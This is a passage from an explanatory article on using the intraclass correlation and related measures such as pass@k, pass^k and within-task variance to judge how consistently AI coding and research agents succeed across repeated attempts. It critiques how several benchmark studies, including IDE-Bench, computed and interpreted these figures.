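| 4 | 0.382 | 0.40 | 0.689 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.341 | 0.36 | 0.675 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.322 | 0.33 | 0.668 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.313 | 0.31 | 0.665 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.304 | 0.31 | 0.662 | 0.66 |

On Level 2 the prediction matches to within rounding, or nearly so. On Level 3 it is somewhat too high at two trials, which is unsurprising with 26 questions that GPT-4o hardly ever answered correctly. Mustahsan and colleagues published six such series, for GPT-4o and GPT-5 on three levels each. In the five other than GPT-4o on Level 3, the two-trial prediction calculated from the 64-trial figure is within about 0.01 of the published value. So they very probably used the formula as printed, and most of what they call convergence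 is the formula's bias shrinking as trials are added.

They were right that using only a few trials overstates the variance between questions, but the subtraction corrects this without extra trials. The corrected estimate is roughly centred on the right value with as few as two trials, although it is noisier than with 64. To measure this noise, Zhou and colleagues estimated the ICC from two randomly chosen runs on half of their problems and compared it with the ICC on the other half. The two differed by 0.10 to 0.11 on average. They still differed by 0.08 when both halves used all five runs, so most of the error came from which problems landed in which half.

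The 64-trial figures themselves are hardly affected. Correcting 0.304 gives about 0.296.

### One-way and two-way forms

The ICC is a family of coefficients. Shrout and Fleiss set out several of them in 1979 for studies in which judges rate the same patients, and McGraw and Wong extended the list in 1996. The forms differ in what counts as disagreement, so two papers can correctly report different ICCs for the same grid.

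The estimate of 0.71 for the six-task grid is the one-way form, which Shrout and Fleiss label ICC(1,1). It assumes that each result is an overall mean plus something for the task plus random error. The attempts have no identity of their own: swapping task D's second and third results changes nothing. Textbooks usually write the formula with mean squares,

ICC(1,1) = (MS_task − MS_within) / (MS_task + (R − 1) × MS_within),

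where MS_task is R times the sample variance of the task means and MS_within is the within-task variance. Dividing top and bottom by R gives the estimator above, subtraction included. (Mustahsan and colleagues name ICC(1,1) as their form, so their formula departs from the definition they cite.)

The two-way form adds a term for the run. This makes sense if the columns of the grid have a meaning, for example if all first attempts took place on Monday and all second attempts on Tuesday, when the model's servers were overloaded. A two-way analysis can estimate how much worse the results were on Tuesday. McGraw and Wong distinguish a "consistency" version, ICC(C,1), which excludes shifts that affect all tasks alike, from an "absolute agreement" version, ICC(A,1), which counts them as disagreement.

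Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *PHYSDESIGNBENCH*, used the consistency version. Their benchmark has 26 tasks in which an agent designs an optical device, such as a filter that separates wavelengths of light, by editing Python code and running physics simulations. The score is a number between 0 and 1, with 0 for an invalid design. Claude Sonnet 5.5, working in the Claude Code harness, attempted every task three times. The formula is

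ICC(C,1) = (MS_task − MS_error) / (MS_task + (K − 1) × MS_error),

with K = 3 runs. MS_error measures the variation that remains after removing both the task averages and the run averages. The result was 0.93.

Momeni and colleagues also published every score, and the one-way form calculated from those scores is 0.93 as well. The two forms agree because the three runs had similar average scores (0.321, 0.303 and 0.322), so there was almost no shift between runs for the two-way form to remove. The choice of form matters slightly more on the six-task grid, where the number of tasks solved per column ranges from two to four. There the two-way form gives 0.73 and the one-way form gives 0.71.

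The one-way form seems the better default for coding assistants because repeated attempts usually have no natural pairing across tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' data, for example, the run number was only a label on requests sent in one batch. Even where runs correspond to days, a developer who gets worse code on Tuesday has experienced a real inconsistency, which the consistency version does not count.

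Whether an ICC describes a single attempt or the average of several makes a bigger difference. The "1" at the end of these labels stands for a single attempt. The forms for averages measure how well a task's observed share reflects its true p. For the average of five attempts, the grid's 0.71 becomes 0.92. Anyone comparing published ICCs has to check that they all refer to single attempts.

### Modelling the success probabilities

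The estimators described so far need only the mean and variance of p across tasks and assume nothing about the shape of its distribution. Assuming a shape lets researchers predict results for more attempts than they ran.

The usual model for pass/fail counts is the beta-binomial. It assumes that each task's p comes from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and that attempts at the task succeed independently with that p. The mean of p is α/(α + β) and the ICC is 1/(α + β + 1). A flat curve, in which every value of p is equally common, has α = β = 1, so its ICC is 1/3. When both parameters are below 1, the curve is U-shaped and most tasks have a p near 0 or 1.

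Matching the grid's mean of 0.533 and ICC of 0.71 gives α = 0.22 and β = 0.19, a deep U. The model then supplies pass@k for any k:

pass@k = 1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)].

Replacing β with α in the numerator of each fraction makes the product equal to pass^k, with no need to subtract it from 1. The model gives a pass@5 of 0.68, close to the observed 0.67, and a pass^5 of 0.38, against an observed 0.33. It also gives a pass@10 of 0.73, which cannot be estimated from five attempts without some assumption of this kind.

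Zhou and colleagues tested the beta-binomial model by fitting it on a random half of their problems and predicting results on the other half, 50 times for each AI model. The predictions of pass^5 missed by 7.9 percentage points on average. Assuming that the second half would have the same pass^5 as the first missed by 7.7, so the beta-binomial model did not improve predictions for a single split. Averaged over the 50 splits, which mostly cancels out chance differences between the halves, its predictions were off by only 1.6 points for pass^5 and 1.0 for pass@3. Raising the average pass rate to the fifth power, which treats all problems as equally hard, was off by about 34 points. The beta-binomial model therefore describes the shape of these data well, at least up to five attempts.

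Extrapolating to much larger k is riskier. Under a beta curve, no task has p exactly equal to 0, so the predicted pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, even when some tasks have faulty tests that no correct program can pass. Five failures in a row are not enough to distinguish p = 0 from p = 0.01, but a task with p = 0.01 has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Zhou and colleagues add that the fit is sensitive to small errors in the between-task variance when α and β are far below 1, as they were for all their models.

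The fitted curve can also improve the estimates for single tasks. With the U-shaped curve as the prior, the estimates for tasks A and E are 0.96 and 0.04, compared with 0.86 and 0.14 under Hariri and colleagues' uniform prior. These are closer to the observed rates of 1 and 0 because the grid is evidence that tasks near 0 and 1 are common. Six tasks are too few to learn a prior from, but the same reasoning applies to Zhou and colleagues' data, where the models on average either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems.

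Hierarchical models extend the idea to several agents at once. The version in Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which can take any value. The log-odds of success are the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, plus an extra term for when an agent is unusually good or bad at a particular task. Abilities, difficulties and extra terms each follow a bell curve, and the aim is to estimate the widths of the three curves. Empirical Bayes chooses the widths that make the observed results most probable. Full Bayesian inference starts with a prior for the widths and reports the range that remains plausible given the results.

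The output of such models is easy to misread, partly because variances of log-odds are on a different scale from variances of p, so the ICCs do not match. The chapter also defines "reliability" as the share of variance that comes from differences between *agents*, with tasks as a source of noise, which suits someone who wants to rank models. The ICC in this section concerns one agent, and its numerator is the variance between tasks.

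The hierarchy can have more levels. Milletarì and Kundu group tasks into business scenarios and apply the law of total variance again at the scenario level. For coding benchmarks, the natural groups are repositories, since tasks from the same project share its language, conventions and often difficulties.

### Intervals and negative estimates

An ICC estimated from a limited number of tasks and attempts needs a confidence interval, and the simplest way to get one is the bootstrap. A program draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the attempts for each task it draws. The program calculates the ICC for this resampled benchmark, repeats the procedure a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

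Each row must be kept together because drawing individual cells would separate the attempts at each task and destroy the pattern that the ICC measures. Momeni and colleagues also redrew the runs within each task. Zhou and colleagues point out that this counts some of the noise between attempts twice, since the observed shares already contain it. On their benchmark, however, it widened intervals for the average score by less than 5%.

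With 99 problems and five runs, Zhou and colleagues' intervals for the ICC are fairly wide. GPT-4.1's ICC is 0.78, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.86. The intervals for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.64 to 0.81) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.75 to 0.90) overlap, so the difference between their ICCs may be due to chance. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a margin of ±0.06 but published intervals only for accuracy. Because ICC intervals shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, an interval based on GAIA's 26 hardest questions would probably be about twice as wide as Zhou and colleagues'.

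The bootstrap nearly fails on the six-task grid. About 9% of the artificial benchmarks contain neither C nor D, the only tasks with mixed results. Nearly all of those benchmarks have an ICC of exactly 1, so the upper end of the interval is 1 whatever the true ICC is.

The subtraction in step 4 can also produce a between-task variance below zero. Suppose an agent makes two attempts at each of three tasks and passes each task once. All the observed shares are 0.5, so their variance is zero. The within-task variance is 0.5, and subtracting half of it leaves −0.25. The ICC comes out at −1, the lowest value possible with two attempts. (With R attempts the limit is −1/(R − 1).)

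A true variance cannot be negative, so a negative estimate means that the observed shares differ less than expected from chance alone. This happens easily when the tasks are few and about equally hard for the agent. Many analysts report zero instead. That is sensible for a single estimate, but averaging many estimates after rounding the negative ones up to zero would bring back an upward bias. Negative estimates are rare on coding benchmarks, because these mix problems a model always solves with problems it never solves. Zhou and colleagues' 16 estimates of between-task variance were all positive, and among random subsets of only 30 problems, 0.6% gave an estimate of zero or less.

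### When attempts are not independent

All these methods assume that attempts at one task are independent and share the same p. If the assumption fails, the split can be badly wrong. For example, if model B's provider stored the first answer to each request and returned it for every repeat, B would pass all five attempts at some tasks and fail all five at the rest. Its ICC would be 1 instead of 0, and no one could detect the mistake from the grid alone.

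Dependence between attempts can also lower the ICC. An agent that can see its earlier failures may deliberately try something different, which makes its attempts less alike than independent ones would be. Running each attempt in a fresh container prevents this.

Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of dependence between runs in two ways. First, they compared pass rates across the five run numbers. These differed by at most 0.8 percentage points with one prompt and 1.4 with the other, no more than chance would produce. Second, they checked whether runs with neighbouring numbers agreed more often than other pairs on problems with mixed results. Neighbouring runs agreed 49.7% of the time and other pairs 51.9%, which gave no sign of dependence.

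Neither check could have caught stored answers, because these would affect all five runs equally. Zhou and colleagues note that stored answers would produce an ICC near 1, and only Qwen-Turbo, at 0.95, came close. The checks also could not detect a gradual change in the service, because the provider processed the requests in an unknown order. Zhou and colleagues suggest recording the time of each request or interleaving the requests for different runs.

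Even when attempts are independent, within-task variance includes more than the model's randomness. Mustahsan and colleagues list tool errors, slow or overloaded services, time limits and inconsistent scoring among its sources. In Zhou and colleagues' test, 7.3% of runs failed because the program exceeded LeetCode's time limit. A program close to the limit can pass on one submission and fail on the next, so the grid can show a difference between attempts even when the code is identical.

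## What does the intraclass correlation say about a model, and what does it leave out?

A high ICC means that knowing which task an agent is attempting removes most of the uncertainty about whether the attempt will pass. Suppose a forecaster predicts each result with a number between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome. If the forecaster doesn't know the task, the best forecast is always pass@1, and the average penalty is the total variance. If the forecaster knows each task's success probability, the best forecast is that probability, and the average penalty falls to the within-task variance. The ICC is the share of the average penalty that knowing the task removes.

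The ICC doesn't measure how good the results are. Swapping every pass and fail would leave it unchanged. An agent that always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the other 99 has an ICC of 1, and so does an agent that always solves 99 and never solves the last. The ICC is undefined for an agent that solves every task every time, because the formula divides by the total variance, which is zero.

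### Two identities

The formula that links pass^2 to the ICC also works in reverse:

ICC = (pass^2 − pass@1²) / (pass@1 × (1 − pass@1)).

pass@1² is the chance that two attempts at separately chosen tasks both pass. The numerator is therefore the extra agreement that comes from repeating the same task. The denominator is the largest value that this extra agreement can have for a given pass@1.

The ICC also shows how well the result of one attempt predicts the next. If the first attempt at a task passes, a second passes with probability pass@1 + ICC × (1 − pass@1). If the first fails, the second passes with probability pass@1 × (1 − ICC). With a pass@1 of 0.5 and an ICC of 0.75, these probabilities are 87.5% and 12.5%. With the same pass@1 and an ICC of 0, both are 50%.

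The other identity concerns the gap between the two scores for two attempts. pass@2 counts pairs with one or two passes, while pass^2 counts only pairs with two. The difference is the chance of exactly one pass, which can happen in two orders, each with probability p(1 − p). Averaging over tasks gives

pass@2 − pass^2 = 2 × within-task variance = the chance that two attempts at the same task disagree.

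In the six-task grid, four of the ten pairs of attempts at task C disagree, as do six of the ten at task D. No pairs disagree on the other four tasks. Averaged over the six tasks, the share of pairs that disagree is 0.167. This equals the difference between the grid's pass@2 (0.617) and pass^2 (0.45), and it is also twice the within-task variance (0.083). In Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode data, two attempts disagree about 8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

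At equal pass@1, a higher ICC therefore means fewer disagreements, a higher pass^2 and a lower pass@2. With more than two attempts, a higher ICC only tends to mean a higher pass^k and a lower pass@k, because the ICC depends only on the mean and variance of the success probabilities. Suppose one model has p = 0.75 on half its tasks and 0.25 on the rest, while another always solves a tenth of its tasks and has p = 0.44 on the others. Both average 0.5. The first has a higher ICC (0.25 against 0.11) but a lower pass^10 (0.03 against 0.10), because only the second has tasks it always solves.

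When pass@1 differs between two models, even the rule for two attempts fails.

### A nearly perfect model with an ICC of zero

Model C succeeds with probability 0.98 on every task. Model D succeeds with probability 0.9 on half its tasks and never solves the rest, like an assistant that works well on a project's Python code but can't handle its Rust code.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
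| Between-task variance | 0 | 0.203 |
| Within-task variance | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| ICC | 0 | 0.82 |
| Chance that two attempts disagree | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| pass@5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Model C is better on every row except the ICC. Its rare failures are equally likely on every task, so knowing the task doesn't help predict them, and the ICC is zero. Model D's ICC is high because it can't solve half of its tasks. On the other half, it still fails five times as often as C.

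Suppose D's developers improve its performance on the weak half of the tasks, so that p becomes 0.9 on every task. Its pass@1 and pass^5 both double, but its ICC drops from 0.82 to 0. Someone tracking only the ICC could wrongly conclude that the update had made the model worse.

### Why the spread of the sample matters

Medical statisticians have long known about this problem. Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, simulated 100 true values and added random errors to produce two measurements of each. The two sets had a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was 0.60 among subjects with a true value of 10 or less and 0.62 among the others. The measurement errors were no larger in these subgroups, but the subjects differed less from one another.

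The ICC depends on the spread of the subjects, as the ordinary correlation coefficient does. Bland and Altman illustrate this for the ordinary coefficient with a study that compared ultrasound estimates of a baby's weight with the actual birthweight. The birthweights had a standard deviation of 1,050 grams, compared with 560 grams in an unselected British sample. Because the study included so many unusually small babies, the correlation would be higher than in a typical maternity ward.

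Researchers can therefore raise an ICC without measuring anything more precisely. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* mentions one way to do this, which is to choose participants who differ more in age. On a coding benchmark, the tasks correspond to the participants. Model B from the earlier examples has an ICC of 0 on its ten tasks. If the benchmark's makers add ten tasks whose faulty tests reject every program, B's ICC rises to 0.43, although B hasn't changed and the benchmark has got worse.

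Psychologists have the reverse problem. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave students well-known laboratory tests twice, about three weeks apart. One test shows a large letter made of small letters, such as an H built from S's, and people usually recognise the large letter faster than the small ones. This effect was "highly robust" and about equally large in both sessions, but its ICC was 0 because the 40 students differed too little in the size of the effect for the test to rank them.

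Another of their tests asks people to report the direction of an arrow surrounded by other arrows. When all the arrows pointed the same way, the students' reaction times had a measurement error of 24 milliseconds and an ICC of 0.74. The extra delay when the arrows conflicted had a smaller error, 15 milliseconds, but an ICC of only 0.40. Hedge and colleagues point out that experimenters want an effect that hardly varies from person to person, because it is easy to reproduce, while researchers who study individual differences want people to vary. The same test can therefore be excellent for experiments but poor for studying individual differences.

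A low ICC is a defect in a test meant to tell people apart. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned versions of such tests that measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials. But developers who use a coding agent want their tasks done and seldom need to rank them by difficulty, so it does not matter to them that model C's results don't separate easy tasks from hard ones.

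### Do the clinical cut-offs apply to software?

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) proposed a scale for clinical researchers that many papers now use to describe ICCs in words. Values below 0.5 indicate poor reliability, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. Mustahsan and colleagues applied the scale to AI agents but left out the "excellent" category. On this scale, model D has good reliability and model C has poor reliability.

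Koo and Li attached more caveats to their scale than later use of it suggests. They wrote that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist, and that a low ICC can result from too little variety among the subjects. Their scale assumes at least 30 varied subjects and three raters where possible. They also wanted researchers to judge reliability by the whole 95% confidence interval rather than the estimate. By that rule, GPT-4.1's ICC of 0.78 on the LeetCode problems would count as "moderate to good", because its interval runs from 0.68 to 0.86. GAIA's hardest level has 26 questions, fewer than the recommended 30.

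Even for human subjects, the cut-offs are largely conventional. Hedge and colleagues cite a scale on which 0.4 is moderate, 0.6 good and 0.8 excellent, so an ICC of 0.65 is "good" on that scale and "moderate" on the other. *The reliability of repeated TMS measures in older adults*, a study of magnetic brain stimulation, uses 0.70 as the threshold for acceptable reliability and notes that it is arbitrary.

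Such a scale is better suited to a clinic than to software testing. A doctor measures patients to distinguish them, so the error has to be small compared with the differences between patients, and a representative sample shows how large those differences are. A benchmark's makers choose its mix of easy and hard tasks, so the differences between tasks depend on their choice. Mustahsan and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. They write that a score in the "poor" range means either that the agent is highly inconsistent or that the tasks vary too little in difficulty, and only the inconsistency would worry a user.

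The labels also give little information about how often results change. With a pass@1 of 0.5 and a "good" ICC of 0.75, two attempts at a task disagree 12.5% of the time. With a pass@1 of 0.95 and a "poor" ICC of 0.4, they disagree 5.7% of the time. A useful threshold for a coding agent would have to be based on how much harm a failure does, and would more naturally be a minimum pass^k than a minimum ICC.

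### The ICC beside accuracy

Mustahsan and colleagues want the ICC reported alongside accuracy and suggest using it as a tiebreaker between agents of similar accuracy. Their example is an accuracy of 73% with an ICC of either 0.66 or 0.30. By the identities, two attempts at the same question would disagree 13% of the time at the higher ICC and 28% at the lower, and pass^2 would be 66% and 59%, respectively. If both agents are tested on the same set of tasks, this is a sound reason to prefer the one with the higher ICC, unless someone plans to run the agent several times and keep the best result.

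They also make the stronger claim that when one agent replaces another inside a larger system, an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too, but their own measurements give reason to doubt this. The last two columns of this table are new calculations from their published accuracies, variances and ICCs. Both models had web search.

| Test | Model | pass@1 | ICC | Two attempts disagree | pass^2 |
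|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 64% | 0.74 | 13% | 57% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77% | 0.50 | 18% | 68% |
| GAIA, Level 3 | GPT-4o | 7% | 0.30 | 9% | 2% |
| GAIA, Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44% | 0.63 | 19% | 35% |

On FRAMES, GPT-5 has the lower ICC, and its answers change more often. Mustahsan and colleagues call it the most accurate and least stable model. But it also answers more questions correctly twice in a row, so a team that rejected it because of its ICC would get a worse system by either measure of success.

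On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-5 has a higher ICC than GPT-4o, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that it is both more accurate and more consistent. GPT-5 is clearly the better model here, but its higher ICC doesn't mean that its results vary less. Two of its attempts at the same question disagree about twice as often as two of GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o nearly always fails.

In both tests, the more useful model has the higher pass^2. Readers can calculate pass^2, pass@2 and the disagreement rate exactly from pass@1 and the ICC, which is a good reason to publish the ICC. For larger k, they would need the success counts for each task or an assumption about the shape of the distribution, such as the beta-binomial model.

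When the ICC is high, an agent mostly fails the same tasks from one run to the next, so a developer can learn a lot from the failures in a single run. When it is low, many of those failures will become passes on a second try, and some passes will become failures. The ICC depends on both the agent and the tasks, so it isn't a fixed property of the benchmark. GPT-4o and GPT-5, for example, have different ICCs on FRAMES.

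### Measures that compare more directly

Within-task variance measures how much results change between runs of the same task, without comparing that change with differences between tasks. Each task contributes p(1 − p), whatever other tasks the benchmark contains. Adding impossible tasks lowers the average, but an analyst can recover the original value by removing them. The disagreement rate contains the same information and is easier to explain. A rate of 0.14 means that about one repeated attempt in seven gives a different result.

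Both measures treat steady failure as equal to steady success, so they can get worse when a model improves. If model D's developers fix the tasks it always failed, so that it now fails them one time in ten, its disagreement rate rises from 0.09 to 0.18. Raising the success probability on any task can never lower pass^k, but pass^k combines ability with consistency. A pass^5 of 0.30 could come from model D or from a model with p = 0.79 on every task, and the two would need different repairs.

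The outcome consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use is another form of within-task variance. Averaged over tasks, (2p − 1)² equals 1 minus four times the within-task variance, so model C scores 0.92 and model D 0.82. An appendix to the paper says the measure is normalised by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy, which would produce the ICC and rank D above C. But the formula in the paper divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any accuracy.

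The formula uses observed shares without correcting for a small number of attempts. With five attempts, a task with a true success rate of 0.5 gets an average score of 0.2 instead of 0. This doesn't affect comparisons between models that had the same number of attempts, as they did in the paper, but scores from studies with different numbers of attempts aren't comparable.

Outcome consistency is not quite independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present all their measures that way. It can't fall below (2 × pass@1 − 1)², so a model with a pass@1 of 0.95 scores at least 0.81 however its failures are distributed. At a pass@1 of 0.5, any score from 0 to 1 is possible.

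### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from early 2024 models such as GPT-4 Turbo to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5. Each model made five attempts at each of the 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks, in which earlier researchers had found errors. They set the temperature to 0 for models that allow it. In further tests, they reworded the instructions, introduced tool errors with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. They also asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task.

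These tests produce twelve measures in four groups. *Consistency* covers outcomes, actions and resource use. *Robustness* compares accuracy under disturbance with normal accuracy, and *predictability* compares an agent's confidence with its actual success. *Safety* covers broken rules and the harm they could do. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

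Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but the overall score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on every run but in a different order. Their confidence ratings came closer to their average success rates, though on GAIA they got no better at identifying which tasks they had failed.

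It is less clear how much this shows about repeated attempts. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, tool errors and altered formats, so these had little room to improve. Outcome consistency can also fall as a model gets better. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5 on a task, consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, while pass^5 rises from almost nothing to 3%. So even if consistency stays flat while accuracy rises, the number of tasks that agents solve every time may be growing.

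The same effect may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. But smaller models probably also fail more tasks on every run, which counts as perfect consistency. Rabanser and colleagues give this explanation for models whose consistency rose on the harder levels of GAIA.

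Neither benchmark tests software development, and each model ran in only one harness per benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. They also warn that a temperature of 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the most accurate settings.

A model with perfect accuracy is also perfectly consistent, so one objection to studying reliability separately is that better accuracy will eventually bring it. Rabanser and colleagues reply that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve. Short of perfect accuracy, one model may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time.

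Li and colleagues' Thinkingbox results support this reply. GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often on the first attempt than the older GPT-5.4, but it solved far more tasks on all twenty attempts.

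## What did IDE-Bench find about the predictability of coding assistants?

Unlike GAIA and τ-bench, IDE-Bench tests software development, and it reports both pass@5 and the ICC for the same models on the same tasks. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a program developers use to write, search and run code. AfterQuery, a San Francisco company, released the benchmark in January 2026. The company sells training data written by professionals, training environments and evaluations to AI developers, according to 智东西's *两个00后给英伟达供数据，估值215亿* (2026).

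Mateega and colleagues wrote ten tasks for each of eight repositories, which include a C++ game engine, a Python toolkit for network logs and a Java web application for smart-home devices. Each task involves adding a feature, fixing a bug, reorganising code or making it faster. None of the repositories was public, so no model could have seen them in training, though AfterQuery has since released the game engine as a sample. The harness imitates editors with a built-in agent, such as Cursor, and has 17 tools for searching, reading and editing files, running commands and testing web applications. The agent runs at a temperature of 0.1 for up to 100 turns. It cannot open the hidden tests, which run only after it stops.

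Fifteen models made five attempts at each of the 80 tasks, 6,000 attempts in all. Newer models have since replaced the ones that did best. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on 30 November 2026 and Claude Opus 4.5 as due to retire in January 2027. GitHub removed GPT-5.2 from most of Copilot in June 2026, according to its *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026). The results are therefore more useful for understanding patterns in the scores than for choosing an assistant. Nobody could repeat the test with the same settings on the newest Claude models, because Anthropic no longer lets users set the temperature.

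### The published scores

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | Average standard deviation | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.00% | 95.00% | 0.092 | 0.0372 | 0.0383 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.50% | 88.75% | 0.045 | 0.0373 | 0.0143 | 0.723 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.75% | 86.25% | 0.027 | 0.0439 | 0.0107 | 0.804 |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Max | 73.75% | 85.00% | 0.101 | 0.0764 | 0.0405 | 0.654 |
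| Qwen3 Max | 65.00% | 76.25% | 0.124 | 0.1221 | 0.0473 | 0.721 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.25% | 71.25% | 0.323 | 0.0662 | 0.1335 | 0.331 |
| Command-R+ | 0.00% | 7.50% | not given | 0.0304 | 0.0304 | 0.500 |

For each task, Mateega and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the share of tests passed across the five attempts, then averaged these standard deviations over the tasks. They call the ICC "reliability". They describe Claude Opus 4.5 as the most reliable model, GPT 5.2 as only moderately reliable although it has the highest pass@5, and DeepSeek V3.2 as unstable.

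GPT 5.2's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on pass@5 is uncertain. Their 95% intervals overlap, with GPT 5.2's starting at about 90% and Sonnet's reaching almost 96%. Comparing the models task by task is a better test, since both attempted the same tasks. GPT 5.2 solved 76 tasks at least once, Sonnet solved 71, and together they solved 77. That means GPT 5.2 solved six tasks that Sonnet never did, and Sonnet solved one that GPT 5.2 never did. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. GPT 5.2's lead over GPT 5.1 Codex Max is much more certain, because GPT 5.2 solved every task Codex Max solved and eight more.

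The claim that GPT 5.2 is less consistent than the two Claude models is well supported. GPT 5.2 and Sonnet have nearly the same between-task variance, so the difference between their ICCs comes from variance across repeated attempts at the same task. GPT 5.2's variance across attempts is 2.7 times Sonnet's and 3.6 times Opus's.

This variation is concentrated in a few tasks. If every task had varied equally, Opus's within-task variance would be 0.027², or 0.0007, but the published figure is fifteen times that. Together, the two columns imply that results varied on at least about 6 of the 80 tasks for Opus, 18 for GPT 5.2 and 62 for DeepSeek V3.2. If those tasks all varied equally, each would have a standard deviation of about 0.4, the same as four perfect attempts and one that passes no tests. Someone who reran GPT 5.2 would usually get the same result, but occasionally a completely different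 one.

### Where the ICC misleads

Cohere's Command-R+ solved no tasks on the first attempt and only six within five attempts, but its intraclass correlation is slightly higher than GPT 5.2's.

The comparison with Qwen3 Max matters more because someone might use that model. Qwen3 Max has a higher average standard deviation and a higher within-task variance than GPT 5.2, so its results change more when it repeats a task. Yet its ICC is 0.721, against 0.493 for GPT 5.2, because its between-task variance is more than three times as large. If GPT 5.2 had Qwen3 Max's between-task variance but kept its own within-task variance, its ICC would be 0.76. Sonnet and Qwen3 Max have nearly the same ICC, but Qwen3 Max's within-task variance is more than three times Sonnet's.

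The within-task column is therefore the relevant one for choosing a predictable assistant. Opus ranks first, Sonnet second, and GPT 5.2 well ahead of Qwen3 Max. Command-R+ also has a low figure, but only because it fails so consistently.

Mateega and colleagues give no intervals for the ICCs. Zhou and colleagues, who also used five attempts per problem, reported intervals of roughly ±0.1 on 99 LeetCode problems. With IDE-Bench's 80 tasks, the ICC gap of 0.31 between Opus and GPT 5.2 is probably real, but Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.655) and Codex Max (0.654) are too close to rank.

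### What exactly varied?

The appendix doesn't state which outcome the two variance components describe, but it is most likely the share of tests passed, as for the average standard deviation. It can't be pass or fail, because Sonnet's components add up to only 0.052. The benchmark's analysis of tool use gives Sonnet's success rate over all its attempts as 83.2%, so for pass/fail outcomes the components would have to add up to about 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.14. If they do describe the share of tests passed, the ICC and pass@5 columns measure different things, because an attempt that fails one test in twelve counts as almost a success in the ICC and as a failure in pass@5.

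It is also unclear whether the between-task variance includes the correction for a small number of attempts. If it doesn't, a fifth of the within-task variance has to be subtracted from it. GPT 5.2's ICC would then fall from 0.493 to about 0.44 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 0.331 to about 0.23, while Opus's would barely change, from 0.804 to 0.80. The correction would lower the ICC most for the erratic models, so it would strengthen the paper's main contrast.

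The published figures allow a rough check of whether the ranking would hold with pass/fail outcomes. GPT 5.2 passed about 337 of its 400 attempts. It made 380 attempts on the 76 tasks it solved at least once, so about 43 of those attempts, or 11%, failed. Fitting a beta-binomial model to the overall success rate and pass@5 also gives an estimate of the pass/fail ICC. Apart from the published ICC, the last three columns below are new calculations of this kind.

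| Model | First attempt | All five attempts | pass@5 | Failures on tasks solved at least once | Pass/fail ICC, estimated | Published ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.0% | 84.2% | 95.0% | 11% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 83.2% | 88.8% | 6% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Max | 73.8% | 72.0% | 85.0% | 15% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.0% | 61.4% | 80.0% | 23% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
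| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.3% | 32.8% | 71.3% | 54% | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The order of the five models is the same under both ICCs. The fitted model also estimates pass^5, which the paper doesn't report, at about 77% for Sonnet and 70% for GPT 5.2. If these estimates are right, Sonnet solves more tasks on all five runs even though GPT 5.2 solves more at least once, a reversal like the one on Thinkingbox. But the counts alone allow anywhere from 33 to 65 tasks solved on all five runs for GPT 5.2, and from 49 to 65 for Sonnet. The success counts for each task would show whether the reversal is real.

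### Retries and the 85% threshold

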